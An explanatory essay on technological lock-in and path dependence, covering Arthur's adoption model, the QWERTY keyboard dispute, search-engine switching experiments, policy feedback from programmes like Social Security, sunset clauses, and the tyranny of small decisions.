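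## Technologies that gain from being adopted

A manager who ignores sunk costs entirely may still be unable to leave a technology, because other people use it too. Economists speak of *increasing returns* when an option pays each user more as more people choose it. Makers improve a machine as customers discover its faults, and a large factory can sell it for less. With a *network effect*, the product itself becomes more useful, as a telephone does when more people have one. Other people's investments also count, since colleges teach the popular program and programmers connect their own software to the system that everybody already has. (Political scientists have applied the same idea to laws and public programmes.)

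### Arthur's model of two technologies

Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) shows how chance can decide which technology takes over a market. In his model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, so the next person is equally likely to be either type. Each person chooses whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment, then keeps it.

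For a person who prefers B, the payoffs are

A: a + gm  B: b + gn

Here m and n are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, g is the gain from each earlier adopter, and b is larger than a. This person will choose A anyway if a + gm > b + gn, which means

m − n > (b − a)/g

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. People who prefer A have a similar threshold for joining B.

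Suppose the gap is 6 for both types and the gain is 2 per adopter. The threshold is then 3. When A leads by exactly 3, a newcomer who prefers B finds the two equally good, and we assume they choose B. When A leads by 4, a newcomer who prefers B chooses A. People who prefer A would choose it anyway, so from then on every newcomer chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

Until one technology leads by 4 and the market locks, each newcomer raises or lowers A's lead by 1 with equal probability. Locking takes 16 adopters on average. If the lead is d, its square becomes either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)² after the next arrival, and the average of these is d² + 1. The square therefore grows by 1 per adopter on average, from 0 at the start to 16 when the market locks. There is a one in eight chance that the first four adopters are all of the same type, in which case the market locks after only four.

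| A's lead | Chance that A takes the market | Subsidy needed to win back a newcomer who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 75% | None |
| 4 | 100% | More than 2 |
| 10 | 100% | More than 14 |
| 20 | 100% | More than 34 |

The person who takes the lead from 3 to 4 settles the market with a purchase no different from those of earlier adopters. After that, the subsidy needed to bring people back to B rises by 2 with each new adopter, so a government that waits until the problem is obvious will pay far more than one that acts early.

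The strength of people's preferences also affects the odds. If people who prefer B cared less, with a gap of 2 instead of 6, A would need a lead of only 2 before they chose it, while B would still need a lead of 4. A would then win two times out of three. An observer who knew everybody's preferences could calculate these odds but couldn't predict which technology would win.

Some technologies instead become less attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur points out that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In such cases, newcomers turn to a rival technology and the two end up sharing the market. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from adoption level off early enough.

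### When anyone could switch but nobody gains by going alone

In Arthur's model, people keep the technology they chose, and later events don't change their payoff. The market locks in because of what newcomers choose. A related kind of lock-in can occur even when people are free to switch at any time.

Suppose 100 city benefits offices use the same computer system. Each office saves one staff-day a year for every other office on the system, because the two can exchange case files without converting them. A newer system would save each office another 20 staff-days a year, but it can't read the old system's files.

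When all 100 offices use the old system, each saves 99 staff-days a year. If they all moved to the new one, each would save 119. But an office that moved alone would save only 20, so each office stays. At least 81 would have to move together for the movers to gain, ignoring any time or money spent on the move.

While fewer than 20 other offices used the old system, any office using it would have gained by leaving. Each later adoption increased what every earlier adopter would lose by leaving. A manager who asked each year whether the office could install different software would have been reassured every time, because it always could.

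If a few offices went first, the rest might follow, but somebody has to be willing to start. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) tested a model of this problem in the laboratory, with moves that players could not take back. Earlier moves strongly influenced the players who moved later, as the model predicts, but players were more reluctant to lead than it predicts.

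### How QWERTY became the standard keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters in his machine jammed if the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys, which had been in alphabetical order, to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout.

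At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival inventors had found ways to avoid typebar jams, some by doing without typebars, so the original reason for the layout was disappearing. Two successful rivals sold an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the main row, which are enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

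David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which people first learned on Remington's layout. He identifies three conditions for lock-in. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its keys, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, QWERTY became cheaper for offices to use as more typists learned it, and more worth learning as more offices had it. Third, typists could not easily learn a new layout, whereas manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

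In 1936 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a keyboard layout that was supposed to be much faster than QWERTY. David reports that, in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, and he concludes that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system".

### Was the rival keyboard any better?

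Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They gave a shorter account in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy study, and got a copy from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts. It compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard, whose speed rose by 75%, with 18 given more training on QWERTY, whose speed rose by 28%. The study did not explain how the Navy had chosen either group. For the Dvorak group it compared the first test with the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting for that would bring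 the gain above 50%, still short of 75%, so this flaw doesn't explain the whole difference. But Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on the new keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training. His test shows that retraining these typists was a bad investment, but it is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, since all the typists already knew QWERTY.

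Other studies found small differences. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak's keyboard after 104 hours of training. If that gain were real and lasting, a typist would have to type for about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, to make up the training time, so many people would sensibly choose not to retrain.

This helps to explain why so few people switched layouts even after computers let them rearrange the keys for free. Liebowitz and Margolis take it as a sign that the alternative offers too little benefit. David would also expect it, because people still have to retrain even when changing the machine is free. Both explanations can be partly right. Typists' training may well have locked in the layout, but the evidence that the world lost much as a result is weak.

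Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that QWERTY won by luck. In the popular story, QWERTY succeeded because the world's only touch typist, who happened to use a QWERTY Remington, won a contest in 1888. They found newspaper reports of many such contests from the same period, including record speeds on a rival machine with a different layout.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The keyboard dispute mixes up several claims, and Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate them into three degrees:

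- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any other. A country that drives on the left loses nothing by it.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have found out, that a better option was available and worth its cost, and still did not get it.

Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake. Reversal may be equally expensive in all three, so its cost alone does not show that anything went wrong.

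Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare. They criticize a later example of Arthur's in which technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and B gives 4, but B improves faster and is better for everyone once there are more than 30 adopters. If people consider only today's payoff, they all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis object that an owner of B who knew these figures could profit by paying the first adopters to join and recovering the cost from later ones. They calculate that, with 100 expected adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win.

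This works if B has an owner with money and foresight. Arthur deliberately assumed that nobody owned or controlled the technologies, which is true of many standards and habits. The objection therefore limits where his model applies but does not refute it.

The history of video recorders supports the sceptics. Sony introduced its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with bigger cassettes and a longer recording time, and within months it was outselling Betamax. Sony lost its lead despite a large head start and a product with network effects, though most households had not yet bought a recorder.

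### Laboratory markets

History offers few clean tests of whether an early lead can lock in a worse technology, because nobody can rerun it with a different technology ahead. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested this in the laboratory. They noted that under standard theory a market can settle on either of two competing platforms, even the worse one. Hossain's university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010) reports that eighty people played in groups of four, choosing repeatedly between two platforms. In most cases, only the worse platform was available for the first third of the game. Every group ended up entirely on the better platform. Even when that platform arrived late and cost more to join, it had 90% of the players after four rounds.

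Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 48 students in Norway and got nearly the same result (*Platform Selection in the Lab*, 2014). They also ran a version with one number changed, using another 60 students.

Each group had two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers. Players earned more if the other type was on their platform and less if they had to compete with their own type. In one version, everybody earned 9 per round if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. Heggedal and Helland raised the reward for being the only player of one's type on the worse platform, with both players of the other type there, from 13 to 24 before an entry fee of 5. In theory this should not matter, because the situation can't last when the other player of that type is earning 1 on the better platform and could earn 7 by switching.

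With the lower reward, the better platform kept more than 80% of the players after the early rounds, except when it was unavailable, but with the higher reward it attracted fewer than 30% in the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland explain this by a simple kind of learning, in which people return to whatever has paid them well before. A player who once earned the large reward goes back for more, others do the same, and the group never settles.

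These groups failed to agree on a platform, rather than getting stuck on the worse one as typists supposedly did on QWERTY. From one round to the next, 27% of players changed platform, compared with 4% in the original games. In the changed games, a head start for the worse platform made players about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one later, which is clearer evidence for path dependence. The estimate for the original games was 9 points but less certain.

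So Hossain and Morgan's result depends on the payoffs they used. Even with those payoffs, it is weak evidence of how quickly a large market would correct itself, because groups of four who play dozens of rounds have a much easier task than millions of strangers who buy a new machine every few years.

### Paying people to try another search engine

Switching search engines takes a few clicks and doesn't cut anyone off from friends or colleagues, yet Google has about 90% of the world market. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why, using a field experiment with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used. Before the experiment, 96% mostly used Google.

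The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three treatments:

| What Google users were asked to do | How many did it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with help to set it up | 1.2% chose Bing | – |
| Use Bing for two weeks for $10, then choose again without payment | 58% accepted | 33% of those who accepted stayed with Bing |
| Make Bing the default for two days for $10, with no reminder afterwards | 81% accepted | 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing after two months |

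Almost nobody wanted Bing when simply asked, so the few clicks needed to switch were not what held people back. But a third of those who had used Bing for two weeks chose to keep it, which was roughly a fifth of everyone who got the $10 offer. Two thirds of those who stayed by choice said Bing was better than they had expected. They had always been free to leave Google, but they had little reason to try Bing and so had never learned what it was like.

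The third group shows another kind of inertia. Of those who kept Bing after the two days, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Any of them could have switched back in a minute. Inattention favors whichever product people are already using, which in this case was Bing.

Increasing returns in the strict sense seem to play a smaller part. A search engine can use records of what people click on to improve its results, so a popular one should get better. Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than the rest.

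They also used a model based on the experiment to compare remedies. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, but would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. If browsers started with Bing and later asked people to choose, Google would lose 15 percentage points of market share and users would be about as well off as before. The participants were richer and better educated than the average American and took online surveys for money, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

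### How southern railways changed gauge in two days

Sometimes the users of a technology can leave it only by switching together, as railways in the American South did in the 1880s. Before the switch, most southern railways had rails 5 feet apart, as they had for about fifty years. Most lines elsewhere in the country used 4 feet 8½ inches or something very close. Trains could not run through from one region to the other, so workers had to move the freight or change the wheels. But a southern railway that narrowed its track alone would have cut itself off from its southern neighbours.

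A few lines with northern connections changed gauge early. In February 1886 the other companies agreed on a date, and crews spent the spring preparing the track. Over about two days from 31 May, they moved one rail three inches inward along more than 11,000 miles of line, while workshops altered the locomotives and wagons. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the northern one for trains to run on both.

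The railways could switch standards more easily than the typists could. The railway companies were few enough for their managers to meet in one room, they all wanted the northern traffic, and moving a rail inward did not require wider tunnels or embankments. No comparable body could set a date for all typists to switch, and no typist could have learned a new keyboard in a weekend.

A government can instead set a date for everyone to switch. Arthur introduces his model with an imaginary island where drivers have not yet settled on a side of the road. Swedish drivers had already settled on the left, and most voters rejected a change in a 1955 referendum. The government later went ahead anyway, and in September 1967 the whole country moved to the right overnight. Sweden could not have switched gradually, because a road on which only half the drivers have switched is worse than either arrangement.

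### Delegating to AI because others do

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who must decide how carefully to check work done by AI. The payoff from delegating when n people do it is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

P is the quality of the results and C is the effort they take, so the first term is quality per unit of effort. The second term is Arthur's gain from doing what others do, where r is the gain per person. P's dependence on n is new. Hila argues that quality may rise at first but falls once delegation becomes widespread, because uncaught errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

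As an invented example, suppose a worker who checks everything gets quality 9 for 3 hours of work, or 3 per hour. A worker who delegates spends 1 hour and gets quality 6 if few others delegate, but 2 if everyone does. Either approach gains 2 if everyone else uses it too.

| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A worker who checks gets | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| A worker who delegates gets | 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

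Each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 4, although each would have got 5 if everyone had checked. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in", in which careful people stop checking because they can't keep up with those who delegate.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is harder to solve than the problem the 100 benefits offices faced. Once all the offices had moved to the newer system, none would want to go back. But workers who all agreed to check their results would each be tempted to break the agreement the next day, so choosing a date is not enough. Hila therefore looks to institutions that can keep enforcing a standard through audits, penalties and rules on disclosing the use of AI.

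The paper is purely theoretical. Hila gives no values for P, C or r and doesn't test the equation on data, and two of its assumptions are questionable. Better models might make fewer errors, so quality could rise over time even as more people delegated. It also isn't obvious that delegation, like a telephone, becomes more valuable as more people use it. Competitors who work faster put slower ones at a disadvantage, but that is pressure from rivals, not a benefit of sharing a network. Hila also considers it plausible that a lasting minority will keep checking, which would leave the lock-in incomplete.

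## Laws and programmes that build their own support

Governments often find it hard to end their own programmes. *Policy feedback* is the effect of an existing policy on later politics. It is self-reinforcing if it adds to the policy's support and self-undermining if it creates opposition.

### How a grant gains defenders

Suppose a city pays households $600 a year if they replace their gas boilers with electric heating, which costs $400 a year more to run. If the council had rejected the grant, each household would have missed a gain of $200 a year. Once a household has switched, repealing the grant would cost it $600 a year. It would then be $400 a year worse off than if the grant had never existed, unless it bought a new boiler.

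Meanwhile the households form an association, heating firms hire more installers, and the city opens an office whose staff depend on the grant for their jobs. The officials who proposed the grant may also want to justify what they have spent. The council can still repeal it by a simple majority, as it could in the first year, but more voters would now lose from repeal, they would lose more, and they have an association to speak for them. If no councillor is willing to face them, the grant is irreversible in practice.

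Social Security, the American public pension system created in 1935, has a larger version of this problem. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, describes the "double payment" that would follow if Congress replaced it with individual savings accounts. Today's workers pay for today's pensions. If they pay a hypothetical 10% of their wages, they would have to put 10% into their own accounts and pay another 10% for people who have already retired. In 1935 nobody was drawing a Social Security pension yet, so Congress could have chosen savings accounts without requiring the second payment.

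### Why politics may correct itself less than markets

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues that the economists' idea of increasing returns, which Arthur had applied to competing technologies, fits politics at least as well. He starts from the fact that people in politics mostly need others to act with them. Joining a new party is pointless unless many others join too, and somebody has to pay to set it up, so existing parties and groups have an advantage. Laws also bind people who dislike them, and these people usually have to plan around the law because they can't switch to another as easily as a customer changes shops. People who hold power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, which gives them more power. And because it is hard to tell which policy caused which result, people tend to notice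 whatever confirms their existing views.

Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on very large American membership associations as evidence of persistence. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept their membership above a threshold, usually 1% of the population, for at least five decades. This fits his argument, but an association can also last because each generation wants what it offers.

Markets have increasing returns too, so Pierson has to explain why a bad choice would be harder to escape in politics. Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that the owner of a better technology could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a constitution or a pension system and collect the profits from improving it. Inefficient public institutions also rarely face a rival that can take their customers and bankrupt them.

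Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The drawbacks of abandoning a bad policy usually appear at once, while the benefits may come after the next election. Finally, people who write laws often make them hard to change, because they expect their opponents to win power one day. Amending the US Constitution, for example, takes large majorities at several stages.

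Pierson supports all this with reasoning and examples, but does not measure how fast governments and firms correct their mistakes. He also notes that governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did when it moved to metric units, though British road signs still use miles. He expects such orders to work mainly where switching is easy for each person and the difficulty lies in getting everyone to do it together, which was also true of Sweden's roads. An order to switch would not help with the second bill for pensions.

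### Order, timing and critical junctures

Pierson illustrates the importance of timing with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. At any point, the expected final share of red balls equals their current share. If the first draw is red, the expected share rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red draw raises it only from 50% to 50.5%, about a thirtieth as much.

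Campbell describes two American cases in which an early programme hindered a later one. The Civil War veterans' pension system was so corrupt that it delayed public pensions for everyone else by decades. During the Second World War, employers began to provide health insurance, which Congress later subsidised through the tax code. By the time reformers proposed a national system, many people and firms had a stake in the existing one.

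Political scientists often call such formative periods critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome under study than choices made before or after. The period only has to be short compared with the process that follows, so a decade can qualify if its effects last a century. A critical juncture must also be defined for a particular institution, since a crisis that opens a country's party system to change may leave its courts untouched.

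Under this definition, a period can be critical even if nothing changes, as when leaders seriously consider abolishing a parliament and then keep it. Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to study these near misses, because anyone who looks only at crises that ended in change will misjudge what caused the change.

They also separate critical junctures from tipping points. At a tipping point, a pressure that has been building for a long time passes a threshold, and no short period stands out as the one in which a choice mattered most. The heating grant is closer to a tipping point. Its support grows a little with every payment, so a historian could not identify the week in which the council lost its chance to repeal it.

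### Social Security and older voters

In the 1950s, when Social Security benefits were modest, older Americans took less part in politics than younger ones. By the 1990s they voted and gave money to campaigns more than any other age group. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Campbell's 2003 book, attributes part of this change to Social Security itself, which gave older people money and free time, made their income visibly dependent on the government, and made them a group that parties could appeal to. When politicians threatened to cut benefits, more older people wrote to them and voted. The benefits survived and continued to support older people's political activity.

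If this is right, the people who depend most on Social Security should be the most active in defending it, even though poorer people usually participate less in politics. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, tested this with survey data. In 1992 the programme supplied 82% of income for the poorest fifth of older people and 18% for the richest fifth. In a 1990 survey, the estimated chance that an older person had complained to an official about Social Security payments fell as income rose. Voting and donating with the programme in mind rose with income up to a point, then fell.

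The pattern fits the theory, but only 235 older people answered these questions. Campbell reports that income was statistically significant for all three activities, but the reported overall fit of the donations model is too weak for income to have been significant there. Some people who complained may have wanted help with their own payments rather than to protect the programme. A survey taken at one time also can't show that the programme made people more active.

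A study of an older programme gives better evidence of cause and effect. Old-Age Assistance, part of the same 1935 law, paid poor older people after an intrusive inquiry into their circumstances. States chose how much to pay and how many people to cover. Ternullo, in *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* (2022), compared changes in turnout between 1932 and 1940 across states that expanded the programme by different amounts, and between counties with many and few older residents. An average rise in payments increased turnout in presidential elections by 0.93 percentage points in the counties with many older people, but covering more people had no such effect.

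A programme can make its recipients more politically active and still weaken the politicians who created it. In Republican-leaning counties the expansion lost Franklin Roosevelt votes, because it brought out older people who tended to vote Republican.

The GI Bill of 1944, which paid for the education and training of returning soldiers, also had political effects. *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement* (Mettler, 2002) reports that 51% of returning veterans, or 7.8 million people, used these benefits. Mettler's *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy* reports that users belonged to 50% more civic associations than non-users. Veterans who chose to study may have been more likely to join associations anyway, and membership does little to protect a programme from repeal.

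This gap is common in the research. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, reviewed 65 quantitative studies and found that effects varied widely in size and were larger on political participation than on attitudes. Most of the studies used data from a single point in time, and some measured outcomes, such as attitudes to immigration, with no clear connection to the policy's survival. The evidence that programmes can change people's political behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that this change keeps the programmes in place.

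### Do crises make governments permanently larger?

Government as a whole can also ratchet upward in size, through a different process from the feedback of a single programme. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that people normally resist higher taxes but accept them in a major war. Afterwards spending falls, but not to its old level, because people have become used to the taxes and the war has drawn attention to social problems. British public spending was roughly an eighth of national income before the First World War and about a quarter in the 1920s.

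Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises in the United States leave behind new government powers and a public more willing to accept them, even if spending falls. The War Finance Corporation of 1918, for example, became a model for an agency that lent to banks and railways in the Depression. Employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943.

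Spending figures alone can mislead. Suppose government spending is 20% of national income and would grow by half a percentage point a year in any case. A war pushes it up to 35%, and six years after the war began it is back down to 23%. Spending would have reached 23% without the war, so the three-point rise is not evidence of a ratchet. A researcher testing for a ratchet has to estimate the trend first, and the result can depend on which years they use for the estimate.

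Karen Rasler and William Thompson's *War Making and State Making* (1985) found that the largest wars permanently raised spending and taxes in four great powers, while most smaller wars had only temporary effects. Randall Holcombe's *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993) found little support for a ratchet in American federal spending. The Second World War shows why researchers can disagree. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to 43% in 1944, but had fallen to 11% by 1948. It then grew again with the Korean War and the Cold War. The case for a spending ratchet is reasonable for the world wars in some countries but weak as a general law. Higgs's claim about government powers is harder to test because there is no agreed way to count them.

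### Policies that lost their support

Some programmes turn people against them. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which protected older Americans against very large medical bills, passed by wide margins. But older people had to pay for it themselves. Those with higher incomes owed an extra premium of up to $800 in the first year, though many of them already had similar insurance, and some of the new benefits were not due to start until later. The organised older voters who had protected Social Security helped to get the act repealed. In October 1989 the House of Representatives voted 360 to 66 for repeal, and most of the act was gone by the end of the year.

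Britain's poll tax, officially the Community Charge, lasted slightly longer. It replaced a local property tax with a flat charge per adult, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. Many people in cheap homes owed much more than before, large numbers refused to pay, and a protest in London turned into a riot. The government announced in 1991 that it would abolish the tax, but it did not restore the old system. The council tax that replaced the poll tax in 1993 combined property values with a discount for people living alone. To reduce poll tax bills in the meantime, the government had raised value added tax from 15% to 17.5%, and the rate has never permanently returned to 15%.

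Support can also fade slowly. Farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups all backed the European Union's early promotion of biofuels. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some environmental groups began to oppose it, and the EU scaled it back without ending it.

Airline regulation is a harder case for the theory. From 1938 an American federal board controlled fares and routes, which protected established airlines and their workers at the expense of passengers. Most of the industry opposed deregulation at first, but Congress passed it in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk stress the influence of economists' arguments and of the political leaders who took them up. Deregulation then created its own defenders as airlines rebuilt their networks and new companies entered the market.

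### What durable programmes have in common

| Policy | Who gained | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | Most retired workers | Current workers | Grew for decades |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | Older people without similar insurance | Older people, especially richer ones | Mostly repealed after a year and a half |
| Poll tax | Small households in expensive homes | Larger households in cheap homes | Replaced within four years |
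| Airline regulation | Airlines and their workers | Passengers | Repealed after 40 years |

Comparing the first three cases suggests that a programme lasts if many people notice what they gain from it before anyone notices the cost. It also helps if those people have made plans they can't easily reverse. The two policies that failed quickly sent large, visible bills to people who could see little benefit. But airline regulation had a well-organised group of winners and costs that passengers hardly noticed, and it still ended. These are famous cases, so they can suggest what makes a programme last but not prove it.

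Coverage under the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, proved much harder to take away than the law's unpopular penalty for people without insurance. In 2017 the Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, yet their attempt to repeal much of the law failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. Later that year they removed the penalty.

Even a generous programme may fail to build support if the way it treats people discourages them from defending it. Campbell's 2012 review describes how recipients of American cash welfare, who had to satisfy caseworkers with wide discretion, came to distrust government in general and participated in politics even less than expected given their low incomes. Congress replaced that programme with a stricter one in 1996.

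### Whether an expiry date helps

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If politicians can't agree, the law ends, whereas a permanent law would stay in force. Suppose two chambers and a president must all approve any repeal or renewal, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a programme, independently of the others. A permanent programme ends only if all three oppose it, so it has a seven in eight chance of surviving. With a sunset clause, it needs the support of all three, and its chance falls to one in eight. Real politicians belong to parties and make deals, so the difference is usually smaller.

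Legislatures often renew laws that are due to expire. Parliament brought back British income tax in 1842 and has never let it lapse since, at first renewing it for several years at a time. The tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it. The US Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Congress gave the 2001 tax cuts an expiry date largely because of Senate budget rules, not to test them, and made most of them permanent in 2013.

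But some laws do expire. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the subsidies for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and it let the increase expire at the end of 2025, although about 22 million people were benefiting from it. Opponents had failed to repeal the original law, but to end the increase they only had to block an extension.

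American states have tried a broader version, in which agencies close unless the legislature reviews and renews them. Colorado passed such a law in 1976, and about 35 states followed. By 1990 roughly a third of these had repealed or suspended their reviews, which took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished about forty agencies.

An expiry date on the heating grant would work best if it came early, before many households had changed their boilers. But the grant is meant to persuade households to change them, and fewer would take the risk if the payments might stop after a year.

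## Many small decisions with one large result

A council has to vote before a heating grant can begin or end. Other changes just as large come about without a vote, because thousands of people each decide something small and nobody decides on the total. The economist Alfred Kahn gave this problem its name in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). (An opponent can also take small steps on purpose, but in Kahn's cases nobody intends the result.)

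### The railway to Ithaca

Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, a town in New York State. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all seasons and weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line did not earn enough to continue, so the railway closed it, to the dismay of travellers.

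Someone who took the car on a dry day was deciding only how to travel that day. The railway had to make one long-term decision based on the total of those choices. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep the railway.

Suppose the line loses $300,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each pay $50 a year to know that the train will run in a snowstorm. Together they value this at $500,000, so a levy of $30 each would keep the line open and leave each of them $20 better off. But the railway sells only tickets, so a resident who drives all winter because the roads stay clear pays nothing for the reassurance.

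Until the last train left, any traveller could have gone back to using the railway. After that, a town that wanted the service back would have needed a company, trains and staff.

Dismay after a line closes is weak evidence that people would have paid to keep it open. The residents might have voted the levy down, in which case closing the line would have been the right decision. Kahn claims only that people's small choices can add up to a result they would not have voted for.

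### Marshes and the Everglades

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Nobody planned this loss, which happened as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. The Everglades in southern Florida deteriorated as people kept adding canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water. Less water reached the national park, droughts did more damage and fires burned hotter.

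These cases differ from Ithaca in who bears the loss. The travellers who neglected the railway were the people who lost it. Someone who fills in a marsh and builds on it may be much better off, while neighbours and fishermen bear the loss. Showing landowners how much marsh was being lost in total would not necessarily change their minds. Filling in even one marsh is also hard to undo, so a strict check on each step might have stopped some of the conversions.

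Odum wrote that it was not clear how anyone could reverse the damage to the Everglades. In 2000 Congress approved a restoration plan that was expected to take more than thirty years and cost $7.8 billion. The estimated cost has since roughly tripled, partly because of inflation. Removing any one of the wells or roads would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

Odum proposed strengthening the government bodies that can consider a whole region. He was not hopeful, because politicians find it much easier to decide about one piece of land than to get a plan for the whole region approved.

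### The self-torturer

One person acting alone can fall into the same trap. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines someone who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may move the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but may never move it back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, but settings far apart feel different, and at 1,000 the wearer would gladly return the whole $10 million to be rid of the pain.

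At every setting, one more step brings $10,000 and adds no pain the wearer can feel, so taking it seems reasonable. Yet the wearer would rather be at 0 than at 1,000. These preferences are *intransitive*: they run in a circle, so they do not pick out a best setting.

A step check would stop the wearer in the first week because the rules forbid going back. But every step would pass a similar test that checks only whether the wearer feels worse than the week before.

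Defenders of standard choice theory, the usual economic account of rational decisions, deny that every step is worth taking. Budolfson (2024) sets out their reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Another $10,000 matters less to someone who is already rich, while another unit of pain hurts as much as the last, so from some setting onward the pain added by the next step outweighs the money.

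Suppose, with invented numbers, that the money at setting n is worth 20√n to the wearer and the pain subtracts n. The total, 20√n − n, peaks at setting 100, where it equals 100. It falls to 0 at setting 400 and to about −368 at setting 1,000. The wearer should stop at setting 100. But the step from 100 to 101 lowers the total by only 0.0025, and no later step up to 1,000 lowers it by as much as 0.7, so the wearer could easily miss the turning point.

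This answer has an awkward consequence for someone who starts at setting 100 and gets a single chance to move up by one. Under choice theory, this person should refuse $10,000 to avoid a difference in pain that nobody can feel.

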